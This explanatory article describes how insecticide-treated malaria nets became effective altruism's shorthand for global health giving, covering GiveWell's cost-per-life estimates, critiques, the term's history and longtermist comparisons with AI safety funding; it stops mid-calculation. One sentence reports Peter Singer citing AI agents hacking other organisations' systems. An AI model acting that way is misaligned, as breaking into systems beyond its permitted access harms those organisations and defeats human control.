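# "Bednets": the malaria net as effective altruism's shorthand for global health

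## How a malaria net came to have a price per life saved

In effective altruism, "bednets" mainly means the insecticide-treated nets that a British charity, the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), buys for households in malarial countries. People sleep under the nets, which block mosquitoes with mesh and kill or repel them with insecticide. The word also stands for giving to health programmes that save lives now and whose effects researchers have measured. People usually contrast such giving with work on risks from artificial intelligence. Nets came to represent it largely because they have an estimated price per life saved.

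Effective altruism is a philosophy and social movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money or time. It took shape around 2010 in Oxford, where the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill urged people to give a fixed share of their income to the charities that achieve the most with it. Comparing charities this way requires measuring a donation's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happens with the donation and what would have happened without it.

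GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, does much of this measuring for global health. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded it in 2007. Its staff estimate what programmes achieve per dollar and direct donations to the best they find. By mid-2026 GiveWell had directed more than $1 billion to malaria prevention, over $600 million of it to nets.

Rob Mather founded AMF in 2004, and it has stayed small, with 15 employees in October 2025. It buys nets, agrees with national malaria programmes where to send them, and pays for surveys that check whether households received them and hung them up. Governments and their partners normally distribute the nets. GiveWell first recommended AMF in November 2011 and, in the same month, published a report on free mass net distribution that focused on work like AMF's (GiveWell 2011).

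### How a net protects, and how researchers know

The mosquitoes that carry malaria bite mostly at night, so a net around a sleeper stops many infectious bites. The insecticide protects the sleeper further. It also helps people who have no net, because it kills mosquitoes that could have bitten them and because sleepers who escape infection cannot pass parasites to other mosquitoes.

*Quantifying the direct and indirect protection provided by insecticide treated bed nets* (Unwin, Sherrard-Smith and colleagues, 2023) uses a model of malaria transmission to separate these effects. In the paper's example, 60% of a population carries the parasite at the start. A year after half the people begin to use treated nets, the share has fallen to about 33% among users and about 47% among non-users. Untreated nets reduce the share in the whole population only to 56%, partly because a mosquito that meets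 an untreated net flies off to bite someone else.

In a trial in western Kenya, malaria fell in areas without nets that were close to areas with them, which is evidence that nets also benefit neighbours. But in a study in The Gambia, non-users in villages with nets had more malaria than people in villages without any. Unwin and colleagues suggest that mosquitoes moving between the villages may have made that comparison less clear.

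The estimate of lives saved rests on randomized trials. In 2004, Christian Lengeler pooled 22 of them for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. Five compared deaths among children with treated nets and children with no nets. The summary in the Effective Health Care Alliance Programme's *Do insecticide-treated bed nets reduce deaths in children?* (2004) gives a death rate 17% lower with treated nets, or about 5.5 lives saved each year for every 1,000 children with them.

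Pryce, Richardson and Lengeler (2018) updated the review in *Insecticide-treated nets for preventing malaria*, and the result barely changed. They included 23 trials, of which 21 were cluster-randomized, 15 of them by village or larger unit. Across five trials with 200,833 participants, treated nets cut child deaths from all causes by 17% (95% confidence interval 11% to 23%). Among children aged 1 to 59 months, deaths fell from 37.8 to 31.4 per 1,000. Pryce and colleagues rated this evidence as high-certainty.

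Randomizing whole villages has the advantage of capturing the protection that net users give their neighbours. Where the comparison villages were close enough to share that protection, as in western Kenya, the trials probably understate the effect of nets. But the evidence is old, as all 23 trials ran between 1987 and 2001. Four of the five that counted deaths against a no-net group took place in parts of Africa with very heavy malaria. The fifth, in Myanmar, was so small that it contributed 0.1% of the weight in the pooled result. Nobody is likely to repeat these trials, since leaving a control group without nets would now be unethical.

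### From dollars to deaths averted

GiveWell gets from trial results to a price by multiplication. The steps are easiest to follow in GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, a page on a grant of December 2024, which works through the case of Nigeria:

- A million dollars, at $20.20 per child, puts about 49,500 children under five beneath nets.
- Some 22% of them would have slept under a net anyway, which leaves about 38,500.
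- The nets protect these children for about 1.2 years.
- Malaria would otherwise kill 0.68% of them a year, and nets prevent 55% of those deaths.

The product is about 170 deaths averted, at roughly $5,875 each. After further adjustments, including one for the chance of displacing other funders, GiveWell's final figure is about $4,300 per life saved.

GiveWell used the same method for its largest grant, which it approved in May 2026 and announced in August. The grant gives AMF $276 million to supply nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2027 and 2029. Part of the money came from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder close to effective altruism. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), the grant will buy 92 million nets and avert about 67,000 deaths. Dividing the money by the deaths gives about $4,100 per death averted.

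GiveWell credits the grant with only about 46 million additional nets, half of those it pays for. GiveWell expects that without the grant, the Global Fund, the main international funder of malaria programmes, would have spent about $115 million buying and delivering nets. With AMF buying the nets, the Global Fund can spend the same sum on delivery alone, so more nets reach households, but some of AMF's nets replace ones the Global Fund would have bought. The grant therefore costs about $6 per additional net, although a net costs only about $2.25 to buy. It takes about 690 additional nets to avert one death, since most people who sleep under them would have survived anyway.

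Nets are unusually effective at saving lives in the Congo because malaria there is so deadly. GiveWell estimates that, without nets, malaria would kill 0.88% of children under five there each year, compared with 0.47% in Côte d'Ivoire. It assumes that 8% of nets are lost before delivery and that 87% of young children use a net after a campaign, compared with about 25% if there is no campaign. Without the grant, roughly 16 of the country's 26 provinces would have had no mass campaign in these years.

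Campaigns in the Congo hand out nets every 30 to 40 months, but only about 47% of nets are still in good condition after 18 months. The share of infants sleeping under a net falls as a result. According to survey data in GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, it is more than 80% in the months after a campaign, around 50% two years later and about 20% after three years. GiveWell therefore set aside $54 million for a second round of nets in up to five provinces with a high malaria burden, on condition that the national malaria programme and its partners agree.

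The death rate is the least certain of these inputs, because it comes from a model that uses little direct data on malaria deaths. GiveWell thinks malaria contributes to 56% of deaths among under-fives in the Congo, but says this figure could plausibly be 30% too high or too low. An error within that range could by itself put the price per life saved anywhere between about $3,200 and $5,900.

Congolese provinces receive nets at different times, which let GiveWell check whether nets still work as the old trials suggest. Its staff compared nearby households on opposite sides of a provincial border, where only one side had recently received nets. Malaria infections and child deaths were both lower on that side. GiveWell was checking its own past grants, and in August 2026 it was still reviewing an outside researcher's attempt to replicate the result. Still, the finding is consistent with the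 trials and comes from the country where the money will go.

### What "16 times the benchmark" means

To compare nets with programmes that mainly raise incomes, GiveWell scores every benefit in units. One unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. In GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023), averting the death of a child under five counts for 116 units. A dollar that only raises the consumption of someone living on $2.15 a day produces about 0.003 units, which GiveWell uses as its benchmark. Its best guess is that a dollar of the Congo grant does 16 times as much good.

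Most of that multiple comes from averting deaths. At the benchmark rate, $4,100 produces about 12 units of benefit. Averting a young child's death counts as 116 units, a little over nine times as much. The rest must come from other benefits, mainly the higher earnings of adults who had less malaria as children. The evidence for that effect comes from two studies of historical campaigns to eradicate malaria. GiveWell has called it speculative and discounts the studies' combined estimate by 70%.

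Since May 2026, GiveWell's bar for funding a programme has been 6 times the benchmark. The bar for its top charities was 8 in December 2024, and GiveWell may lower it when it expects to have more money to give away. In GiveWell's sensitivity analysis for the Congo grant, its largest, the 25th percentile is 5.4 times the benchmark and the 75th is 20.8. By this estimate, there is at least a one-in-four chance that the grant falls below the current bar.

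Older accounts describe these figures as multiples of the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers, and readers who still interpret them that way will overrate the nets. Until November 2025, GiveWell based the benchmark on the cash programme of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives money unconditionally to poor households. GiveWell (2024) raised its estimate of that programme's cost-effectiveness, chiefly because the transfers also increase consumption among people who receive nothing. GiveWell (2026) now puts the programme at three to four times the benchmark, whose value has hardly changed. By these estimates, the Congo grant is about four to five times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly's cash transfers. GiveWell describes all such numbers as "extremely rough" and advises against taking them literally.

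### Objections to the estimate

In a 2024 *Wired* essay attacking effective altruism, the philosopher Leif Wenar faulted GiveWell for keeping silent while studies appeared on the possible harms of using nets for fishing. The journalists Kelsey Piper and Dylan Matthews had earlier answered the worry that fishing makes nets less effective against malaria than donors believe. The trials compared people who received nets with people who did not, regardless of how the nets were used. In one Kenyan trial, about a third of the nets were not in proper use, and the researchers still counted those households. The 17% fall in deaths therefore already allows for misuse at the rate found in the trials. Cochrane's *ITNs* cautions that coverage and use may be lower outside trials, but GiveWell estimated in 2023 that 63% of distributed nets are in use, close to the roughly two-thirds in the Kenyan trial.

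That reply does not cover damage to fisheries. The count of deaths from all causes should have revealed any large toxic effect on children in the trial villages, but it would not have revealed a slow decline in fish stocks. Researchers who looked into the toxicity of net insecticides in water found no data either way, though they noted that tropical inland fisheries had collapsed before mass net distribution began.

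Wenar also asked whether a donor deserves all the credit for a life that the developers of nets helped to save. The price per death averted does not depend on the answer, because it measures what changes when the donor gives. A child's survival can depend on both the donor and the developers.

Resistance to insecticide is a more serious problem because it has spread widely since the trials ended. Standard nets use pyrethroids, which many mosquito populations can now survive. Pryce and colleagues found no convincing evidence that this had weakened the nets' effect on people's health. They pointed to a trial in Ivory Coast in 1999 and 2000, where one of the main mosquito species was strongly resistant but nets still cut malaria episodes by 57%. Five years later, Unwin and colleagues wrote that evidence of weaker protection was building. In their model, resistance reduces the protection the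 insecticide adds but not the protection from the net as a barrier, and treated nets still work better than untreated ones. GiveWell's 2023 estimate includes a reduction of 5% to 30% for resistance, depending on the place and the nets in use.

Manufacturers have responded with new kinds of net. One adds piperonyl butoxide (PBO), a chemical that blocks the enzyme that resistant mosquitoes use to break down pyrethroids. The Cochrane review *Piperonyl butoxide (PBO) combined with pyrethroids in insecticide‐treated nets to prevent malaria*, which covers 15 trials, found that these nets kill more mosquitoes than standard ones where resistance is high and that they probably reduce infections. Other nets carry a second insecticide, chlorfenapyr. In Nigeria, AMF used local data on resistance to choose between the types for each state. It is less certain how long the newer nets last, and GiveWell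 has paid for studies of this in Nigeria and Cameroon.

GiveWell worries that its money will displace money from other funders. In the previous round of Congolese campaigns, it supplied 36% of the funding and the Global Fund 49%. This time GiveWell will supply roughly two thirds, and the Global Fund is expected to supply $115 million but has not committed to it. The Global Fund caps the share of its malaria money that any one country can receive, so it is less likely that it would have filled the gap alone. The figure of 46 million additional nets already allows for some displacement in this round, but displacement in later rounds is harder to account for. When GiveWell made its December 2024 grant, it said it had not explicitly considered how its giving might change other funders' plans over the longer term. If they cut their own malaria budgets because they rely on GiveWell to pay for nets,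 the true price per death averted will be higher than $4,100.

Even a perfect count of deaths would not settle how much preventing a death is worth compared with improving a life. *The elephant in the bednet*, written by Plant, McGuire and Dupret for the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that rates charities by their effect on how satisfied people say they are with their lives, compares AMF with StrongMinds, a charity that treats depression through group therapy. They show that the ranking depends on two philosophical choices.

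One choice is how to explain why death is bad. Under deprivationism, death is bad because it takes away good years, so the youngest victims lose most. On the time-relative interest account, an infant's death counts for less because the infant has little psychological connection to its later self. Epicureans hold that death is not bad for the person who dies. The other choice is where to set the neutral point, the level of life satisfaction at which living is neither good nor bad for someone.

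If a typical person saved by AMF gains 50 years at a satisfaction of 4.95 out of 10, those years are worth about 247 point-years under deprivationism with a neutral point of 0. At the $3,000 per death that Plant and colleagues took from GiveWell, and with smaller benefits added, AMF then produces 90 point-years per $1,000, compared with 77 for StrongMinds. With a neutral point of 5, the added years have slightly negative value. On the assumptions least favourable to saving lives, StrongMinds is about 12 times better. The institute has since revised its estimate for StrongMinds, so these ratios are dated, but AMF's own score still varies just as widely with the philosophical assumptions.

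GiveWell agrees that its estimates rest on value judgements, and it offers donors a tool for trying out their own. It set its weights by surveying its staff, its donors and people in the communities it aims to help. Plant and colleagues object that GiveWell gives no public reasons for preferring one weight to another, and the survey does not provide any. In their own figures, AMF stays ahead of GiveDirectly, which gives cash, except under the assumptions that place the least value on saving lives. AMF beats therapy only under deprivationism with a neutral point below 1. There is little evidence on where people place that point. A survey of 70 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya put it at 0.56, and one of 75 people in Britain put it at about 2.

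## What people mean when they say "bednets"

For all the doubts about it, GiveWell's price per life saved gave effective altruists something to compare other uses of money with. They began to mention nets in arguments that had little to do with malaria. "Bednets" now has four common uses, which overlap:

- A yardstick for other spending. In a 2015 book by the journalist Larissa MacFarquhar, Toby Ord asks whether going to a movie helps people in poor countries "as much as if I provide them with bednets". Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, collects this and similar comparisons. The short form is "does it beat bednets?"
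- A name for global health giving as a whole. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, writes of "the movement that funded bednets and cheap housing". The article goes on to list malaria medicine, vitamin A and childhood vaccination as well, so "bednets" stands for all of them.
- The opposite of work on AI risk. In 2016 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, mentioned causes "in between malaria nets and AI", such as biosecurity.
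- The movement's public face. In 2018 Jan Kulveit, who ran a summer school on rationality, complained that its outward-facing ideas were "easily digestible, like anti-malaria nets", while its inner circle held very different ones. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, quotes both Bensinger and Kulveit in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*.

### From a literal word to a shorthand

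The earliest dated examples are literal. On 24 February 2008 Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, commented on a GiveWell blog post that had made him reconsider his donations to net programmes. After reading more of the research, he thought "bednets may be effective after all". A 1996 paper had raised doubts about the long-term benefit of nets, but its estimate of that benefit was a guess based on the ages at which people catch malaria in different places. In October 2009 GiveWell also used the word literally when it asked how much more money net distribution could absorb, a question it knew of nobody trying to answer.

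Other early writers were more interested in the cost of saving a life than in nets. Carl Shulman, later an influential thinker in the movement, had to remind another commenter that $1,000 was the cost of saving a life, not the price of a net. On LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, the post *Utilitarians probably wasting time on recreation* uses AMF to put a price on leisure. It subtracts the age of a typical beneficiary, taken as 28, from local life expectancy and divides the result by the cost of saving a life. This gives the years of life a donated dollar buys, and so the cost of an evening off work. The post calls AMF GiveWell's top-rated charity, so it must date from November 2011 or later.

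The other uses were all emerging by June 2012 on Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians. In *Why people give to developing-world charities*, Pat (2012) asked why so many effective altruists supported such charities when animals and future people far outnumber the world's poor. Pat compared these charities with groups that try to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Pat also asked, "Is there evidence that bed nets and deworming promote growth?", using two programmes to stand for a whole field. Pat suggested that some people might favour health charities for "public image", because others are more willing to give to them.

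The record of these years is incomplete because Felicifia has been defunct since 2014 and much of the early discussion took place in comments. Older examples may well exist, and no known text shows when "bednets" became a shorthand. Much of the discussion later moved to the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, where *Are you sure you want to donate to the Against Malaria Foundation* argued that the charity may leave the size of the population largely unchanged, because parents have fewer children when they expect more of them to survive. It concluded that total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, should probably fund work on existential risk instead.

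In the press, the contrast goes back at least to August 2015, when Dylan Matthews reported for Vox from an effective altruism conference at Google and worried that the movement was turning from global poverty to AI. That year, the London Review of Books reviewed William MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* under the title *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*. More journalists took up the subject in 2022, when MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a defence of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Gleiberman sums up their question as "what happened to the bednets". The philosopher Alice Crary (2023) describes a movement that began with global poverty and factory farming and later produced longtermism.

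### What the word leaves out

"Near-term" describes when the benefits arrive, "global health and development" names a field, and "evidence-based giving" sets a standard of proof. Nets meet all three descriptions, which makes it easy to treat them as one. Other causes separate them:

| Cause | Near-term? | Global health and development? | Evidence when donors pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | Yes | Yes | Strong |
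| Malaria vaccine research | Within years, if it succeeds | Yes | Incomplete |
| Farm animal welfare | Yes | No | Weaker |
| AI safety, for the sake of people now living | Yes, if it succeeds | No | Mostly argument |

Cash transfers usually count as "bednets" in the broad sense. In November 2012, GiveWell recommended that donors give 70% to AMF, 20% to GiveDirectly and 10% to SCI, a deworming charity, according to peterhurford's Felicifia post *GiveWell's New Top Charities (And Proposed Split!)*. But cash mainly raises people's consumption, so calling all of these "bednets" hides the choice between saving lives and raising incomes. Cash has also been a benchmark for other aid. Olvera notes that the American aid agency USAID began testing some of its programmes against simply giving people money.

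Funding a malaria vaccine trial targets the same disease as buying nets, but the donor takes a different kind of risk because the trial's result is not yet known. Olvera credits effective altruism with funding the final trial of the first cheap and highly effective malaria vaccine for children. Gleiberman traces the movement's interest in unproven ideas with large possible benefits to September 2011, when GiveWell started a project to look for them, two months before it first recommended AMF. Using "bednets" to mean global health makes the whole field sound like the cautious choice, although it has long included funding for unproven ideas.

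The contrast between nets and AI leaves out farm animals, although saving human lives affects them because people eat meat. MacAskill discussed this objection in November 2012 under his LessWrong post *Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, and Meta-Charity*. He estimated that an American eats about 2,100 factory-farmed chickens in a lifetime. Each lives about six weeks, so a year of American life requires about 3.6 years of chicken life. If a chicken's life is ten times as bad as an American's is good, the American's diet does 36 times as much harm as their life does good. MacAskill presumed that people in poor countries eat far fewer animals, and he still thought it right to save their lives.

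AI safety work counts as near-term if its purpose is to stop AI from killing people who are alive today. *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x risk*, an EA Forum post, makes a short case for work on existential risk that starts with the Green Revolution and the eradication of smallpox, which saved people then living. Someone who funds AI safety to protect people alive today may care about exactly the same people as a donor to AMF. They disagree about evidence, since researchers can test nets in a trial but can't run a trial to measure how much a research project lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Contrasting AI safety with "bednets" makes this look like a disagreement about whose lives matter.

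### Were bednets a front?

Matthews and Crary describe a movement that changed course. Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, argues instead that its leaders cared about existential risk from the start and that the agenda was "hidden in plain sight". She spent four years reading effective altruists' online posts and analysed 4,836 texts, without interviewing anyone.

In her account, the movement uses the same words with newcomers and insiders but means different things by them. Newcomers learn that impartiality means caring about people however far away they live, while insiders take it mainly to mean caring about people however far in the future they live. She also points to the founders' careers. In 2007, Ord had the idea for Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income. He was then working at the Future of Humanity Institute under Nick Bostrom,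 the philosopher best known for writing on existential risk. Nick Beckstead, a co-founder of the Centre for Effective Altruism, appeared in the media as a donor to the global poor while he was writing a dissertation on the far future.

Weiss-Blatt goes further, saying the founders planned "from day one" to mislead donors and new members. The best evidence for this is advice to keep quiet about existential risk. In 2011 a Felicifia user called utilitymonster, who had ties to the Centre, recommended talking about "lives saved" in public while letting "hardcore members hear about x-risk". The blogger Scott Alexander, who supported AI risk charities, wrote in 2015 that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued that year that the movement's public face had to be "sending money to Africa", not existential risk. But neither Alexander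 nor Yudkowsky founded GiveWell, Giving What We Can or the Centre, so their advice is weak evidence of what the founders planned.

MacAskill helped to found two of those organisations, which makes his remarks more important. In June 2012, in a Felicifia discussion about donating to the Centre, he wrote that new effective altruists tend to start with poverty or animals and that the arguments about existential risk often convince them later. Weiss-Blatt's conclusion also quotes him as writing in November that "alleviating global poverty is dwarfed by existential risk mitigation". In the original, those words come in brackets at the end of his reply about meat-eating, after the condition "if you take the arguments about x-risk seriously". Weiss-Blatt includes the condition earlier in the article but leaves it out of the conclusion.

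In the same reply, MacAskill argued that almost all the good of saving a life comes from slightly speeding up technological progress, which benefits the far larger population of the distant future. If the life itself is worth 1, he suggested, the harm to farm animals might be 10 and the gain from faster progress 1,000. So by 2012 he was defending even malaria charities mainly by their effect on the far future, which a newcomer who had read only about the cost of saving a life would not have guessed.

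Yet MacAskill wrote this in public, under a post asking for donations. According to the post, Giving What We Can worked only on poverty, while 80,000 Hours, his careers advice group, was open to any cause. The post also cited a survey of 26 members of 80,000 Hours, in which 61% planned to give to poverty charities and 34% to work on existential risk. In *Where I'm giving and why*, from December 2013, MacAskill said he had donated to AMF and four similar groups to show support for them. He thought the Centre for Effective Altruism and a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk were among the places where money would do the most good.

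Effective altruists can therefore reply that both concerns were public from the start. Felicifia's users were comparing them in September 2011, in *Cost-effectiveness of charities including existential risks*. But newcomers may not have known this, since few people who watched a TED talk about charity would have gone on to read Felicifia. In *Bizarre Failures to Acquire Relevant Evidence* (2013), MacAskill told a critic not to judge his colleagues by material written for newcomers.

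The charge is weakest for donors. People who gave to AMF paid for nets, and Giving What We Can at the time counted only gifts to charities in the developing world towards its pledge. Recruits had more reason to complain, because they could lose time or choose a different career. Sam Hilton, who had organised groups for the movement, wrote in 2020 of feeling that an 80,000 Hours coach had a "hidden agenda" to push AI work. A 2019 guide acknowledged that mentioning only popular causes could mislead people, and advised organisers to mention a wider range.

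Another reply is that different people hold the two concerns. Many members gave to poverty charities because they thought that was best. Gleiberman agrees that they were sincere, but answers that the leaders who set priorities and control the money mostly favour work on existential risk. Yet even people near the centre of the movement were less certain than the charge implies. In June 2012 utilitymonster, who a year earlier had advised keeping existential risk for "hardcore members", only leaned towards favouring it. In the discussion that Pat had started, utilitymonster defended nets and deworming at length as a cheap way to promote economic growth.

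People also change their minds without deceiving anyone. One member who came for GiveWell's charities took years to accept the case for existential risk and wrote in 2022, "I never felt duped or bait-and-switched". MacAskill wrote in the same year that helping unknown future people had "initially left me cold". That may be true of his first reaction, but he also presented *What We Owe the Future* as the case that would have convinced him a decade earlier, although his LessWrong reply shows that he already gave the far future great weight by late 2012. A change of mind explains little in Ord's case, since Bostrom introduced him to existential risk in 2003, four years before Ord thought of Giving What We Can, and he may have cared about both existential risk and global poverty.

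### Bednets as a defence in 2026

In September 2026 the US Department of War posted on X that it was focused on "Americanism, not effective altruism". The Trump administration had been accusing effective altruists of promoting "AI doom", and an internal White House memo accused them of "putting shrimp over families". In October, two defenders of the movement responded with arguments that relied on bednets.

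Olvera, who came to effective altruism while working as a diplomat in West Africa, began a list of the movement's achievements with about 340,000 lives saved, mostly young children's. The philosopher Peter Singer (2026) used the same figure in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*. He repeated his old argument that anyone who passed a child drowning in a shallow pond would jump in, and said that donors can likewise save children by paying for bednets. He contrasted this with the administration's cuts to foreign aid, which he blamed for hundreds of thousands of deaths.

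The 340,000 is GiveWell's estimate for all the charities it funds, so it includes lives saved by other programmes. It is a good answer to the claim that effective altruists neglect families, but it is irrelevant to whether they are right about AI. Olvera called the people who expect AI to wipe out humanity a loud minority and said AI safety was becoming a separate movement. Singer gave effective altruism credit for the AI warnings, citing recent cases of AI agents hacking other organisations' systems. In a 2015 book he had treated the subject as a curiosity at the edge of the movement, writing, "If these discussions lead in strange directions, never mind".

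## The argument that AI risk matters more than bednets

The best-known argument for putting AI ahead of nets uses nets as its yardstick. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, argue that the most important feature of our biggest decisions is their effect on the far future, meaning everything from about a century ahead. Hilary Greaves, like MacAskill, is an Oxford philosopher. Applied to AI, their argument has four premises:

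1. The expected number of future lives (the average over possible futures, weighted by probability) is vast.
2. Money spent on AI safety slightly lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would end that future or permanently spoil it.
3. To value an action, add up its effects on everyone's wellbeing and weight each possible outcome by its probability.
4. By that measure, nothing that nets do for people in the next century comes close.

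For nets, Greaves and MacAskill took GiveWell's figure at the time, about $4,000 per life, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. For AI they multiplied two assumptions. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1% or more over the coming century, and they supposed that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. A billion dollars then lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, and $100 lowers it by one in a trillion. The rest depends on how many future lives are at stake:

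| Estimate | Expected future lives | Lives saved by $100 on AI risk | Lives saved by $100 on nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 10²⁴ | 1 trillion | 0.025 |
| Low | 10¹⁸ | 1 million | 0.025 |
| Restricted | 10¹⁴ | 100 | 0.025 |

Only the last column is based on trials. The restricted estimate assumes ten billion lives per century for a million years, all on Earth. In *Summary*, a short version of the paper, Thornley gets the same number from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years. The higher estimates add small chances that people settle space or that conscious digital minds exist. Greaves and MacAskill meant their 0.1% risk of an AI catastrophe as a cautious minimum, since a survey of 352 AI researchers had given a median of 5%. They did not derive the 1%, and they acknowledged having no hard quantitative evidence on what AI safety work achieves.

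Greaves and MacAskill could draw on published cost estimates for pandemics and asteroids, but they had to assume the numbers for AI. That matters most on the restricted estimate, which leaves out space settlement and digital minds, because there only AI saves more lives per dollar than nets. On that estimate, $100 spent on preparing for pandemics saves 0.02 lives and $100 spent on detecting asteroids saves 0.00003, both fewer than the same amount spent on nets.

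### How large is the future?

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) accepts premise 3 for the sake of argument but disputes the estimated number of future lives. If humanity faces a risk *r* of extinction in every century, its chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as *n* grows. At 20% per century, not far above Ord's estimate of one in six for this century, humanity can expect about four more centuries. The restricted estimate then falls from 10¹⁴ lives to 4 × 10¹⁰, and in Greaves and MacAskill's calculation, $100 spent on AI risk saves about 0.04 lives, hardly more than $100 spent on nets. If the risk is 1% per century, it saves about one life.

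Thorstad also objects to the assumption that the future will hold as many people as it can. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere, and one projection he cites has only 20 to 30 billion people still to be born, even if nothing kills humanity off. That would lower the estimate for $100 spent on AI risk to 0.02 or 0.03 lives saved, about the same as for nets.

But anyone who believes in a 20% risk per century probably attributes much of it to AI, so they can't also keep the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%. If AI accounts for 10 of the 20 percentage points, and $1 billion still prevents 1% of AI catastrophes, $100 saves about four lives.

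The risk may also change over time. An EA Forum post, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, treats superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) as a danger humanity faces only once. If the superintelligence is friendly, it might remove the other dangers. The post estimates a 5 to 10% chance that something will make humanity permanently safe. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, likewise argues that even a low chance of lasting safety keeps the expected future enormous.

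When asked why they chose 5%, the forum author answered, "Just my subjective judgement." Thorstad said in February 2025 on *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, that he sees no good evidence for a permanent fall in risk. But the reply doesn't depend on the chance being as high as 5%. With the restricted estimate and Greaves and MacAskill's other inputs, AI work beats nets unless the chance of lasting safety is below about one in 4,000. It is hard to be that confident about the next thousand centuries, so I don't expect Thorstad's point about population to settle the matter unless there are also doubts about premise 2.

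He also told Pierson and Gibert that he doesn't think existential risk is very high or that the work donors fund does much to reduce it. Greaves and MacAskill show that if the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001% and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk, $100 saves 0.001 lives on the restricted estimate, far fewer than it would save if spent on nets. They call that combination of assumptions unreasonable but admit that the question is contentious, and they list the cost-effectiveness figures among the weakest points in their case.

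### Can tiny chances and tiny benefits add up?

Under premise 3, a donor should prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion lives to saving a thousand for certain. Many people balk at this, and philosophers call the preference fanatical. Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most likely ways for their argument to fail. They reply that theories that avoid fanaticism also have odd results, because at some point a slightly lower chance of success must outweigh any increase in the number of lives that could be saved.

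They add that the chances here may not be so small. By their figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing catastrophe, and people wear helmets to guard against the one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 35-mile cycle ride. This argument is stronger for a government or a large foundation than for someone with $10,000 to give, whose chance of preventing catastrophe is one in ten billion.

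Another objection is to adding up benefits across people. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, a Rethink Priorities paper by Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author, starts from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if you could not justify it to each person it affects. Its leading defender, T. M. Scanlon, imagines a technician called Jones who is getting painful shocks from television equipment during the World Cup final. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for ten minutes for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks you should rescue Jones, because no viewer has a complaint as serious as his and the viewers' complaints can't be added together.

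Fischer and the co-author extend this to risk. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. You can protect either Amy or the 200, but not both. Protecting the 200 prevents two deaths on average, while protecting Amy prevents half a death, but Amy has by far the strongest claim to protection, so a contractualist would probably protect her. A child without a net is in a position similar to Amy's. People who don't yet exist have almost no claim, because any particular one of them will almost certainly never be born.

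GiveWell's figures for Nigeria imply that a net lowers a young child's risk of death by about 0.45 percentage points. The $1 billion of spending that Greaves and MacAskill consider would lower everyone's risk by 0.001 percentage points, about 450 times less.

A commenter on the post replied that the answer depends on how much is spent. More money for nets reaches more children without protecting any one child much better, whereas more money for AI safety keeps lowering the same people's risk. If a very large programme cut the chance of AI killing everyone by one percentage point, it would do more for the average child than a net does. A child with a weak immune system might gain 15 points from a net, so the programme would have to cut the risk by much more to do better for that child. Fischer and the co-author concede that a big enough reduction would win even under contractualism, but they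 doubt that most people's estimates of the risk, and of how far spending can reduce it, are high enough.

### Cluelessness

In 2016 Greaves questioned whether anyone can know that nets do good overall, because saving a child affects the size of the population, the economy and the climate for centuries. With a trivial choice, such as whether to go shopping today, nobody has reason to expect the remote effects to be good rather than bad, so they cancel out. With nets there are reasons on both sides. More surviving children may mean more inventors and a more stable country, or more carbon emissions and pressure on resources, and it may be impossible to weigh these against each other.

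One EA Forum writer tried to weigh the effects of saving lives in the Congo. The writer imagined a programme that saves 2% of the population but leaves it only 1% larger, because parents then have fewer children. The extra people would emit 0.12 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which might raise the chance of an existential catastrophe by one in 150 million. But a slightly richer and calmer country might also mine more lithium for electric cars, which could avoid some 20 million tonnes of emissions over two decades. The writer reached no conclusion. One guess about lithium is enough to reverse the result, so the exercise illustrates Greaves's problem but does not solve it.

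The problem affects AI work too. Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI safety research aims directly at the far future, and that it would be too pessimistic to think this research is as likely to backfire as to succeed. They also imagine medieval longtermists, who might have tried to improve the future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force. Thorstad thinks some AI safety work has already backfired. He blames lobbying about existential risk for a backlash that left deepfake pornography and AI fraud under-regulated. Greaves has said that she bases her own donations on GiveWell's recommendations.

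### Counting only people now alive

Much of this dispute disappears if the comparison leaves out future generations. Thorstad remarked in 2025 that people worried about AI were beginning to argue that nobody needs to be a longtermist to share the worry. The sum is short:

- At about $4,100 per death averted, $1 billion for nets averts some 243,000 deaths.
- About 8.2 billion people are alive.
- So $1 billion for AI safety does as well if it lowers the chance that all of them die by 243,000 ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.003 percentage points.

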